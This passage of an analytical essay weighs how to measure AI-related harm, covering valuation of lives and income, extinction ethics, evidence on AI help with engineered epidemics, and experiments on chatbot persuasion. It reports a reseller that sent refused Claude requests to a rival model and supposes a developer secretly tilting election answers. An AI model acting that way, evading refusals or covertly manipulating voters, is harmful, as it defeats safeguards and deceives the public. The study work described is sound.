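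Poverty raises a harder problem, because willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Kearsley assumes that the value of a statistical life grows in proportion to income. In a country with a tenth of American incomes, that would put the value of a life at $1.4 million, and an epidemic would seem a tenth as bad as the same epidemic in the United States. American agencies avoid this problem at home by using one figure for rich and poor, which is a moral decision that can't be inferred from anyone's behaviour.

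The arithmetic also stops making sense for very large disasters. Pricing the deaths of all 8.2 billion people at $14.2 million each gives $116 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's output, which nobody could pay. The calculation is less absurd for a million deaths, but the $14.2 million figure comes from choices about small individual risks, which are still very different from a disaster of that size.

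A count of deaths also leaves out age. Kearsley gives a value of $611,000 per year of life at a 3% discount rate, so a death at 20 counts for more than a death at 80. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice the adult figure, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a critic who saw no sound rationale for the idea. The weight given to age matters for epidemics because some diseases kill mainly the old and others kill young adults.

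Refusing to price lives also causes a problem, because a comparison made in dollars then counts deaths as zero. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone, and kept only the cost of pollution rules to companies, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026), an account openly hostile to the decision. The practical choice is between an explicit price that people can dispute and a hidden one, such as the $100,000 per death in the five-level rubric.

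### Why totals miss inequality

Dollar totals let gains cancel losses, a defect that matters most for economic harm. Suppose AI cuts a worker's pay from $40,000 to $20,000 and adds $20,000 to the income of an owner who already makes $4 million. Total income stays the same, so a scale that records only changes in total income shows no harm.

Economists deal with this by measuring welfare instead of dollars. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) proposes weights under which a dollar's worth of impact represents the same welfare at any income. The simplest version takes welfare to be the logarithm of income, which makes a given percentage change matter equally to everyone:

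- Worker: ln(20,000 ÷ 40,000) = ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Owner: ln(4,020,000 ÷ 4,000,000) = ln 1.005 = +0.005

The worker's loss is about 139 times the owner's gain if the elasticity of marginal utility is 1.0, the logarithmic case. This elasticity measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which tells British officials how to weigh costs over time, uses 1.0 and mentions other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.3 the worker's loss is about 600 times the owner's gain, and at 1.5 about 1,700 times. The exchange is a large net harm at all three values, but the ratio of loss to gain is about twelve times as high at 1.5 as at 1.0.

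One reason to distrust income weights is that the result depends largely on the chosen elasticity, which the evidence doesn't settle. Some people also think a government should not count one citizen's dollar for more than another's. The White House budget office issued guidance that allowed income weights in November 2023 and withdrew it in February 2025 (Dudley 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*).

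Many economists have the more practical worry that weights can justify wasteful projects. A scheme that spends $60,000 to protect a poor family's $25,000 house can pass a weighted cost-benefit test, even though the family would prefer $40,000 in cash, which would save the taxpayer $20,000. This is a good argument against choosing projects by weighted totals, but a weaker one against using weights to measure harm. The owner could in principle give the worker back the $20,000, but unless that happens, the worker still has to live on half as much.

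Income weights can also offset the lower prices put on lives in poorer countries. If willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to income, as Kearsley assumes, and the value of a dollar falls in the same proportion, as it does in the logarithmic case, the two effects cancel. A life priced at $1.42 million in the poorer country gets a weight of ten and counts for $14.2 million.

The five-level rubric has no weights, and none of its ten kinds of harm covers unemployment or the distribution of income, although "inequality and unemployment" was one of the risks experts had to rate. One anonymous panel member noticed similar gaps when rating AI systems that work less well for some groups. This expert pointed out that certain companies would gain from this and asked whether to treat it "as a wash". The same expert also asked what to compare the harm with. For example, some formulas overestimate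 kidney function in certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The harm could include all those deaths, or only the ones that a realistic alternative would have prevented. That alternative might be an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance might not cover.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents one at a time on a related scale, which covers the ten kinds of harm and three more. This scale also misses diffuse harms such as labour displacement, as its makers warn.

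### How many people, for how long, and whether anyone can undo it

Deaths and welfare losses are easier to compare when severity is split into the number of people affected, how much each loses per year, and how many years the loss lasts. Multiplying the three gives a rough total. By this measure, a harm that reduces the value of each year of life by 2% for 50 million people over 40 years is as bad as one that reduces it by 40% for the same number of people over two years, though the second would get far more news coverage.

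Measuring harm to people requires deciding which people to count. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising projects, defines social value to include justice, security and distributional effects as well as money, but only for UK residents. That limit makes sense for a road bypass, but for an engineered virus that could spread worldwide, it would exclude more than 99% of the people at risk.

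The rubric doesn't specify whether to count damage per year or over the full five years of the study. One member of the expert panel thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the damage from biased AI systems below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the damage over five years would total $100 billion, enough for a catastrophe, but the damage in any single year would fall in the gap above level 4. The ambiguity matters most for slow harms, because a sudden disaster does most of its damage within a year.

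A harm that nobody can undo lasts indefinitely, and people can't correct it once they learn it was a mistake. A government can bring back a tax it regrets abolishing, but it can't recall a pathogen after letting it loose. So if two outcomes look equally bad today, the irreversible one is worse. The five-level rubric grades reversibility only for environmental damage, from "reversible" to "irreversible". For democracy, it just uses the word "lock-in" at the top level.

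### Extinction and people not yet born

Human extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument about its severity at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the partial war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the total war 82 million more. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the partial war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because survivors of the partial war could rebuild. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so civilisation so far could be a tiny fraction of its whole history, and the total war would prevent the rest.

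The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the value of reducing extinction risk in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, with lives of about a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If we accept this calculation, almost any change in extinction risk outweighs every other harm discussed here. Bostrom also applied the argument to permanent tyranny, since it could waste the same future.

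Philosophers have challenged every premise of this argument. One premise is that it is bad for possible people not to come into existence. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we should make people happy, but that creating more happy people is morally neutral. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the 8.2 billion people who die, but it would not harm those who would otherwise have been born later, because they would never exist.

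Parfit objected to views that count only harm to particular people. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so two centuries later a different set of people is alive. If a harm must make some particular person worse off than they would have been, a policy that leaves all those people in misery harms none of them, because without it they wouldn't exist. Few accept that conclusion, but someone can reject it and still disagree with Bostrom by holding that people owe decent conditions to whoever comes to exist and have no duty to bring anyone into existence. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what living people do, from cancer research to raising children, would lose its point if nobody came after them. This loss makes extinction worse than its death toll alone, even if harm to future people isn't counted.

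The size of the future is also in doubt. David Thorstad showed in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023) that a high risk of extinction weakens the case for reducing it. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four centuries' worth if the risk is 20%. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and later risks stay the same, the expected gain is *f* × *v*. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of one century, whatever *r* is. Bostrom's enormous numbers apply again if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and the risk later falls close to zero, but nobody has strong evidence on whether that is so.

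Discounting gives the future even less weight. HM Treasury's discount rate includes 0.5% a year for pure time preference, which means counting welfare for less simply because it comes later. At that rate, a life in 1,000 years counts for about 1/150 of a life today, and the entire future, however long, is worth about 200 years of welfare at the present level. The Treasury intended the rate for roads and hospitals, and most philosophers who write on the subject reject pure time preference between generations, since date of birth seems no better a reason than place of birth to count a person for less. Officials haven't settled the rate either, and the Treasury has published documents from a review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026).

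Even people who accept all the premises may object to the multiplication. If a one-in-a-hundred-million change in probability can outweigh 50 million certain deaths, the decision depends entirely on someone's guess at the probability. The safest way to use Parfit's argument in a scale is to give existential catastrophe its own level, above every recoverable disaster, without trying to specify how many times worse it is. That is enough to keep extinction out of the same category as a million deaths, whether one ranks it higher for Bostrom's reason, for Scheffler's or simply because it can't be undone.

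### An epidemic, a century of dictatorship and halved incomes

Three hypothetical outcomes show how much the method matters. In one, an engineered epidemic kills 2 million people worldwide. In another, a country of 50 million people lives under a dictatorship for a century, with secret police and no elections but no mass killing. In the third, AI permanently cuts the pay of 100 million workers from $40,000 to $20,000, and the $2 trillion a year they lose goes to 100,000 owners who previously made $4 million each.

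| | Epidemic | Dictatorship | Halved incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level on the rubric | 5 | 4, or 5 as lock-in | 5 on workers' losses, 1 on the net loss |
| Direct deaths | 2 million | None | None |
| Net dollar loss, with deaths at $14.2 million | $28.4 trillion | Possibly none | None |
| Years it lasts | A few | 100 | Indefinite |
| What people can undo | Societies recover, the dead do not | The regime can fall, but generations have lived under it | A government can tax and redistribute |

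The rubric rates the epidemic adequately, though it would give the same rating to an epidemic a thousand times as deadly. The other two outcomes could each be rated at more than one level. The dictatorship lasts a century but not forever, so an expert could reasonably call it either a takeover or a lock-in. The workers lose $100 billion every 18 days, but the financial loss is zero if the owners' gains are counted against it.

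Counting deaths or dollars misses the harm of the dictatorship, whose economy might even grow. Years of life allow a comparison. If the epidemic's victims had about 41 years left on average, which is the American life expectancy at 40 that Kearsley uses, the epidemic destroys 81 million years of life. The dictatorship affects 50 million people for 100 years, or 5 billion years of life. It is worse than the epidemic if living without political freedom removes more than about 1.6% of the value of a year. At 10%, it would be six times as bad. Nobody has measured this percentage in a way that would convince a sceptic, and it would vary with the regime. But 1.6% is about six days a year, and many people would give up more than that to live in a free country.

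If welfare is logarithmic in income, the owners' gains offset very little of the workers' losses from halved incomes. Each owner's income rises from $4 million to $24 million, but the owners' combined gain in welfare is only about a quarter of 1% of the workers' combined loss, so it is fair to count nearly all of the $2 trillion. At $14.2 million a life, that equals about 141,000 deaths a year, and the total passes the epidemic's 2 million after 14 years. Kearsley's tables use two discount rates for future losses. At 7% a year, the lost income and the epidemic are almost exactly equal, and at 3% the lost income is more than twice as bad. These figures exclude deaths that may follow from losing work or pay.

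On these assumptions the epidemic is probably the least severe of the three, but that ranking depends on its size. An epidemic that killed 50 million people, a commonly cited figure for the 1918 influenza, would outweigh the lost income at either discount rate. It would also outweigh the dictatorship, unless living without freedom takes away more than 40% of the value of a year. Pathogens can also kill far more people than that, while the loss of income is limited because wages can't fall below zero.

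The most questionable assumption in the third case is that the loss is permanent. In a working democracy, 100 million people who had lost half their pay could vote to tax 100,000 owners, and the $2 trillion would still be there to tax. If incomes stay halved for generations, the political system is probably no longer working properly, and the country is also suffering part of the harm in the second case.

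## Biological harm: what AI adds to the danger of an engineered epidemic

The comparison of three outcomes assumed that an engineered epidemic had already killed 2 million people. Causing such an epidemic takes several difficult steps, and AI makes one more likely only if it helps with those steps or leads more people to attempt them.

### Five steps from intention to epidemic

An attacker has to plan the attack, acquire a pathogen or the means to make one, produce enough of it in a form that works, and release it where it will infect people. The pathogen then has to spread to people who were not near the release. Failure at any step means no epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The hypothetical percentages below illustrate the arithmetic.

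| Step | Without AI | AI perfects the planning | AI helps with production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Acquisition | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Production | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Release | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Spread | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Whole chain | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

Perfect planning only doubles the attacker's chances, because that step already succeeds half the time. Help with production raises them fivefold here and could in principle raise them twentyfold. A chatbot that can supply more knowledge of virology than any terrorist has therefore adds a lot of danger if terrorists fail in the laboratory because they don't know what to do, but little if they fail because they are clumsy or badly equipped.

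AI could also change how many people try to cause an epidemic. If there were 20 attempts in a decade, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 0.4%. If AI improved the odds to 1 in 1,000 and its reputation led 100 groups to try, that chance would rise to about 9.5%.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to ask whether the danger comes mainly from the many actors with few resources or from a small number of powerful ones. In their model the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a state laboratory has a 90% chance of success at each of five steps and an amateur has a 5% chance, the laboratory succeeds 59% of the time, and it would take about 1.9 million amateur attempts to match one of its attempts. With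 only two steps, it would take 324. *Who Should We Fear More* warns that weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. AI that removed a step, for instance by running the laboratory equipment, could therefore matter more than AI that gave better advice about every step.

### Why contagion makes the worst cases so much worse

Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so an attack with it can harm only the people the attacker exposes, and killing ten times as many takes roughly ten times the effort. A contagious pathogen can spread beyond the people first exposed, so the death toll can grow without further effort from the attacker.

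Epidemiologists measure contagion by the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each case infects. If *R* stays below 1, the outbreak dies out, and 10 initial cases lead to about 10 ÷ (1 − *R*) cases in total, or 50 if *R* is 0.8. If *R* is 2 and nobody reacts, the same 10 cases lead to about 10 million new cases in the twentieth round of infection alone. In the simplest epidemic model, such a disease infects about 80% of the population before it dies out. It would kill about 65 million people worldwide if 1% of those infected died, and about 650 million if 10% did.

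Real outbreaks seldom follow that course, because people stay at home and companies develop vaccines. But the death toll depends on the pathogen and the response, and hardly at all on how rich or well organised the attackers were. Biological harm therefore has an extreme upper tail, meaning a small chance of an enormous death toll.

Contagion also discourages many attackers, because nobody can aim a pandemic and it would kill their own supporters too. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports no evidence that any state tried to build a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's survival. It adds that a state might still want one as a deterrent, especially in an unstable world or if the treaty banning biological weapons broke down.

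### What past epidemics and attacks suggest

The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 are the only two respiratory pandemics since 1900 to have killed more than 10 million people within a few years. The World Health Organization attributes about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 to COVID-19. Two such pandemics since 1900 is a base rate of about one every 60 years, which is a first guess at how often they will happen again. HIV has killed more than 40 million people, but over four decades. Natural diseases can therefore spread on this scale, and modern medicine doesn't always stop them in time.

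Deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people, at least outside wartime. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* recounts how Japan used plague to start an epidemic in China during the Second World War. The Soviet Union later developed pathogens that were more virulent or harder to treat. Private groups have had much less success. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its several attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. It killed people with the nerve gas sarin instead. The anthrax letters of 2001 did kill people, and the FBI held a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory responsible, but he died before any trial. Scientists at a Swiss workshop described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* named the letters as the only large-scale misuse of biological research so far, and most of them rated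 the risk of such misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats.

There is no confirmed case since 1945 of anyone deliberately causing a large epidemic. But if the true probability were 3.7% a year, or about 31% over a decade, there would still be a 5% chance of going 80 years without one, so the record can't confidently exclude a risk of that size. It also doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near that high, and almost all of the record predates AI systems that could have helped.

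People may already have started one pandemic by accident. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

### What 153 novices achieved in a laboratory

The best evidence about production comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly gave 76 of them access to the internet without AI, and 77 access to the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters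 switched off.

Participants received a list of goals and an inventory of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions for the experiments. Together, the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether a person could complete three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

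Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because the tasks were so hard, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

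AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

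The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose only after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also make success less likely.

Multiplying that estimate along the chain would overstate the advantage. Three tasks at 1.4 each would give about 2.7, but the same model's estimate for completing all three is only 1.32. One likely reason is that the people who can pass every task are the most able and need the help least. The multiplication in the hypothetical table has the same weakness if it uses average chances for a mixed group of attackers.

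The trial also covered only part of the process. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, treated the tasks as separate exercises, and simplified some of them. Someone working alone would have to arrange the laboratory and materials, then combine the tasks into one project. So even the nine people who succeeded did not show that they could carry out a whole project, let alone an attack.

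### Tests on a screen

AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Those with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

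That comparison somewhat overstates the novices' ability relative to the experts, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time. But AI systems working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best performance the models could offer.

Zhang and colleagues also cite the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve practical problems in virus experiments. The leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even within their own specialities. People usually learn this kind of troubleshooting from a supervisor. Yet models of the same generation made little difference to whether novices completed the laboratory tasks.

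In other trials, participants plan an attack. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. It had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with its model and some without. Anthropic's later trials used more qualified people. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but even the best plans were not fully workable. The low feasibility scores in the Mythos 5.2 exercise fit this pattern, in which AI improves plans but does not yet make them good enough to carry out.

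### Software that designs proteins and genomes

Chatbots mostly explain what scientists already know, while biological design tools propose new protein or DNA sequences. These tools are AI models trained on large collections of existing sequences. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using such models, called Evo, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

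That result was remarkable, but designing a new human pathogen would be much harder. The viruses were among the simplest known, more than nine in ten designs failed, and finding the working ones took a skilled team. Evo's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

General-purpose models are starting to help people build their own design tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who used Claude to catalogue venom molecules and set up software that optimised new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the same software could have searched for molecules that paralyse. Another researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so neither project could have led directly to an epidemic.

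A chatbot that helps beginners mainly increases the number of people who could copy a known pathogen, which raises the likelihood of an attack. A design tool instead helps people who are already skilled, and it might one day lead to a pathogen worse than any in nature, which would make the worst attacks more severe. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about this effect on severity by testing novices.

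### What the developers conclude

Companies draw a similar line between known and new weapons, which Anthropic covers in levels CB-1 and CB-2 respectively. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model counts as "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. GPT-Rosalind-6 has this rating. A model counts as "Critical" if it could, among other things, enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat.

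A company may assign a model to a risk level without having shown that the model has reached it. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which it describes as a precaution because the model's test results no longer let it rule out the danger. OpenAI first applied its "High" rating to a biological risk in July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Because companies assign these ratings before they have proof of the danger, the ratings are poor evidence that a novice with a chatbot could now make a weapon.

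Anthropic's conclusions about how much its models could help experts have become less reassuring. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but it was unsure how much the model might speed up people with expertise. It released the stronger Claude Mythos 5 the same month and judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, then released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

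Outsiders have few ways to check these judgments. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. According to the review, the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026, three models and more than three months before Mythos 5.1. An old test can become so easy that it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a dangerous one. Anthropic has a commercial reason to find that its models fall below the CB-2 level, although it also has a reason to advertise how capable they are.

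### What Anthropic found among its users

Besides trials of what people can do with AI, there are company records of what some people try to do with it. Anthropic's misuse report describes five biological cases from 2026, without naming the countries or institutions. One is the blocked request about chikungunya, which came through a service that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't operate. The service's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer whatever Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

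In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters restricted the work to its weakest models, and the company describes the models' contribution as mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research into how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system, which took about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated purpose was to weaken the virus. The remaining cases are the two projects on venoms and toxins.

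How alarming this is depends on the researchers' intentions, which remain unknown. Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, told The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, but the published evidence doesn't establish that. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

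Weber's suspicion has some historical support, since researchers can work for a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research. In any case, all five users were working scientists, the group to watch according to Sandberg and Nelson's model, and none resembled the novices in the laboratory trial.

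### How far hands-on skill still protects people

People who think the danger is modest can point to a long run of false alarms. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) disputes the "myth" that amateur biology will put the means of an attack in terrorists' hands. It quotes a prediction from 2003 that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off" and one from 2008 in which people of average intelligence create new organisms in a garage. More than twenty years after the first prediction, no such attack has happened. Much of biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising and can't easily put into words. The trial seems to confirm this. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any chatbot, and within the AI group, heavier AI use had no clear link to success in growing cells.

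In reply to Sandberg and Nelson, Montague (2023) argues that developing a biological agent capable of very serious harm takes a research programme large enough for intelligence agencies to detect. Montague reads the earlier paper as saying that most of the danger comes from numerous amateurs, but this is true in that paper's model only when the chain is short. The two papers are closer on the main point than Montague suggests, because both focus on well-equipped programmes.

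People who think the danger is large reply that the trial is out of date, because it ended in August 2025 and its participants had the models of that summer. Their best argument is that the novices failed partly for lack of accurate information, and accuracy is what has improved most in AI since then. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, yet more than half of the people without any AI managed it. Far fewer could assemble DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and supplies, and the chatbots often gave wrong answers on that task. Hong and colleagues also mention newer biology software that makes fewer errors with sequences, and they caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

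This weakens the claim that a lack of laboratory skill will prevent an engineered epidemic, but it doesn't show that a novice could succeed today. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and a few more correct answers may only get people as far as the next obstacle. Better advice alone can't get them the materials, particularly if companies that make DNA to order check what their customers want it for.

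The trial is least relevant to trained biologists. They already have the manual skills and often the equipment, so their remaining gaps are more likely to be in knowledge, planning or time, which AI is good at filling. On the present evidence, a skilled team with AI is therefore a greater worry than a novice with AI. Skilled biologists are far rarer than novices, and very few of them want to kill anyone, but one of them may have sent the anthrax letters of 2001 without AI.

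Automation could change that order. If robots or commercial laboratories carried out experiments from written instructions, nobody would have to do the laboratory work themselves, and novices would no longer need manual skill or months of practice. The 2025 results would then have little bearing on novices either, because every participant in that trial had to do the laboratory work in person.

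## Social harm: persuasion, shared facts and political control

Unlike an engineered epidemic, which needs an attacker who gets every step right, much social harm builds up from millions of conversations, posts and search results that each do very little. AI could cause such harm by persuading individuals, by filling the sources everyone consults with false or worthless material, and by making people depend on it for company or thinking. It could also help a small group seize or keep political power, which may take a deliberate plot. The experimental evidence is strongest for persuasion.

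### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading chatbots against people who persuade competitively or for a living. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

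| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Later, 43 of them returned to study the AI that had beaten them, using a tool that showed what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

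The AI systems lost their lead and tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers limited them to human speed and length. Normally, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the AI systems also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that their advantage lies mostly in the quantity of information.

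The fourth experiment used real money, though only a small amount. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p compared with the control group, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) helps explain these results with a larger set of experiments, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told to argue from facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Giving a model personal information so it could tailor its arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

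The researchers got better results with a cheap technique. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change the listener's mind, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial system. Restricting the biggest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from people with modest resources.

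Persuasive models were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o argued from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, since ordering a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. Listeners were poor at spotting the falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

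### From one conversation to an electorate

AI's effect on a population depends on how many people talk to it, how long they stay persuaded and what the other side tells them, so a 13-point shift in a survey doesn't mean that AI could persuade 13% of a country. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

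Getting people to talk to a chatbot at all is even harder. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

These figures allow a rough calculation for a campaign that shows the same offer to 130 million American adults. It assumes that people respond at the same rate, that every conversation works as well as in the 2026 experiments, and that each point on the opinion scale means one person in a hundred changes sides. It also assumes that the opposing campaign wins back half of those people.

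| Stage | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the offer | – | 130 million |
| Have a conversation | 0.88% | 1.15 million |
| Change their minds at once | 12.9% of those who talk | 148,000 |
| Remain persuaded months later | 1.9% of those who talk | 22,000 |
| Remain after the other side's campaign | Half | 11,000 |

Applying the survey result directly to all 130 million would have given 16.8 million people, about 1,500 times as many. The smaller number could still decide a very close election, such as Florida's in 2000, which had an official margin of 537 votes. A campaign could also avoid most of the decay by holding the conversations in the last week before the election. But the experiments measured opinions on policy, and voters are often attached to a party for other reasons. Scaling Laws' *The Persuasion Machine* (2026) reports that chatbots shifted opposition voters' candidate preferences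 by 3 to 10 points, though stating a preference is not the same as voting for that candidate.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison strongly favours the chatbot because it assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of it. The median expert they surveyed put the figure for advertisements at 14%, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter.

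The calculation changes if people already use the chatbot, because the developer doesn't need advertising to reach them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content can reach hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely hundreds of times more persuasive. In a survey reported in Arab News' *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look for election information. If a developer secretly tilted the answers that two in five of the same 130 million adults receive, and the lasting effect was only a tenth of the experimental one, about 99,000 people would change their minds.

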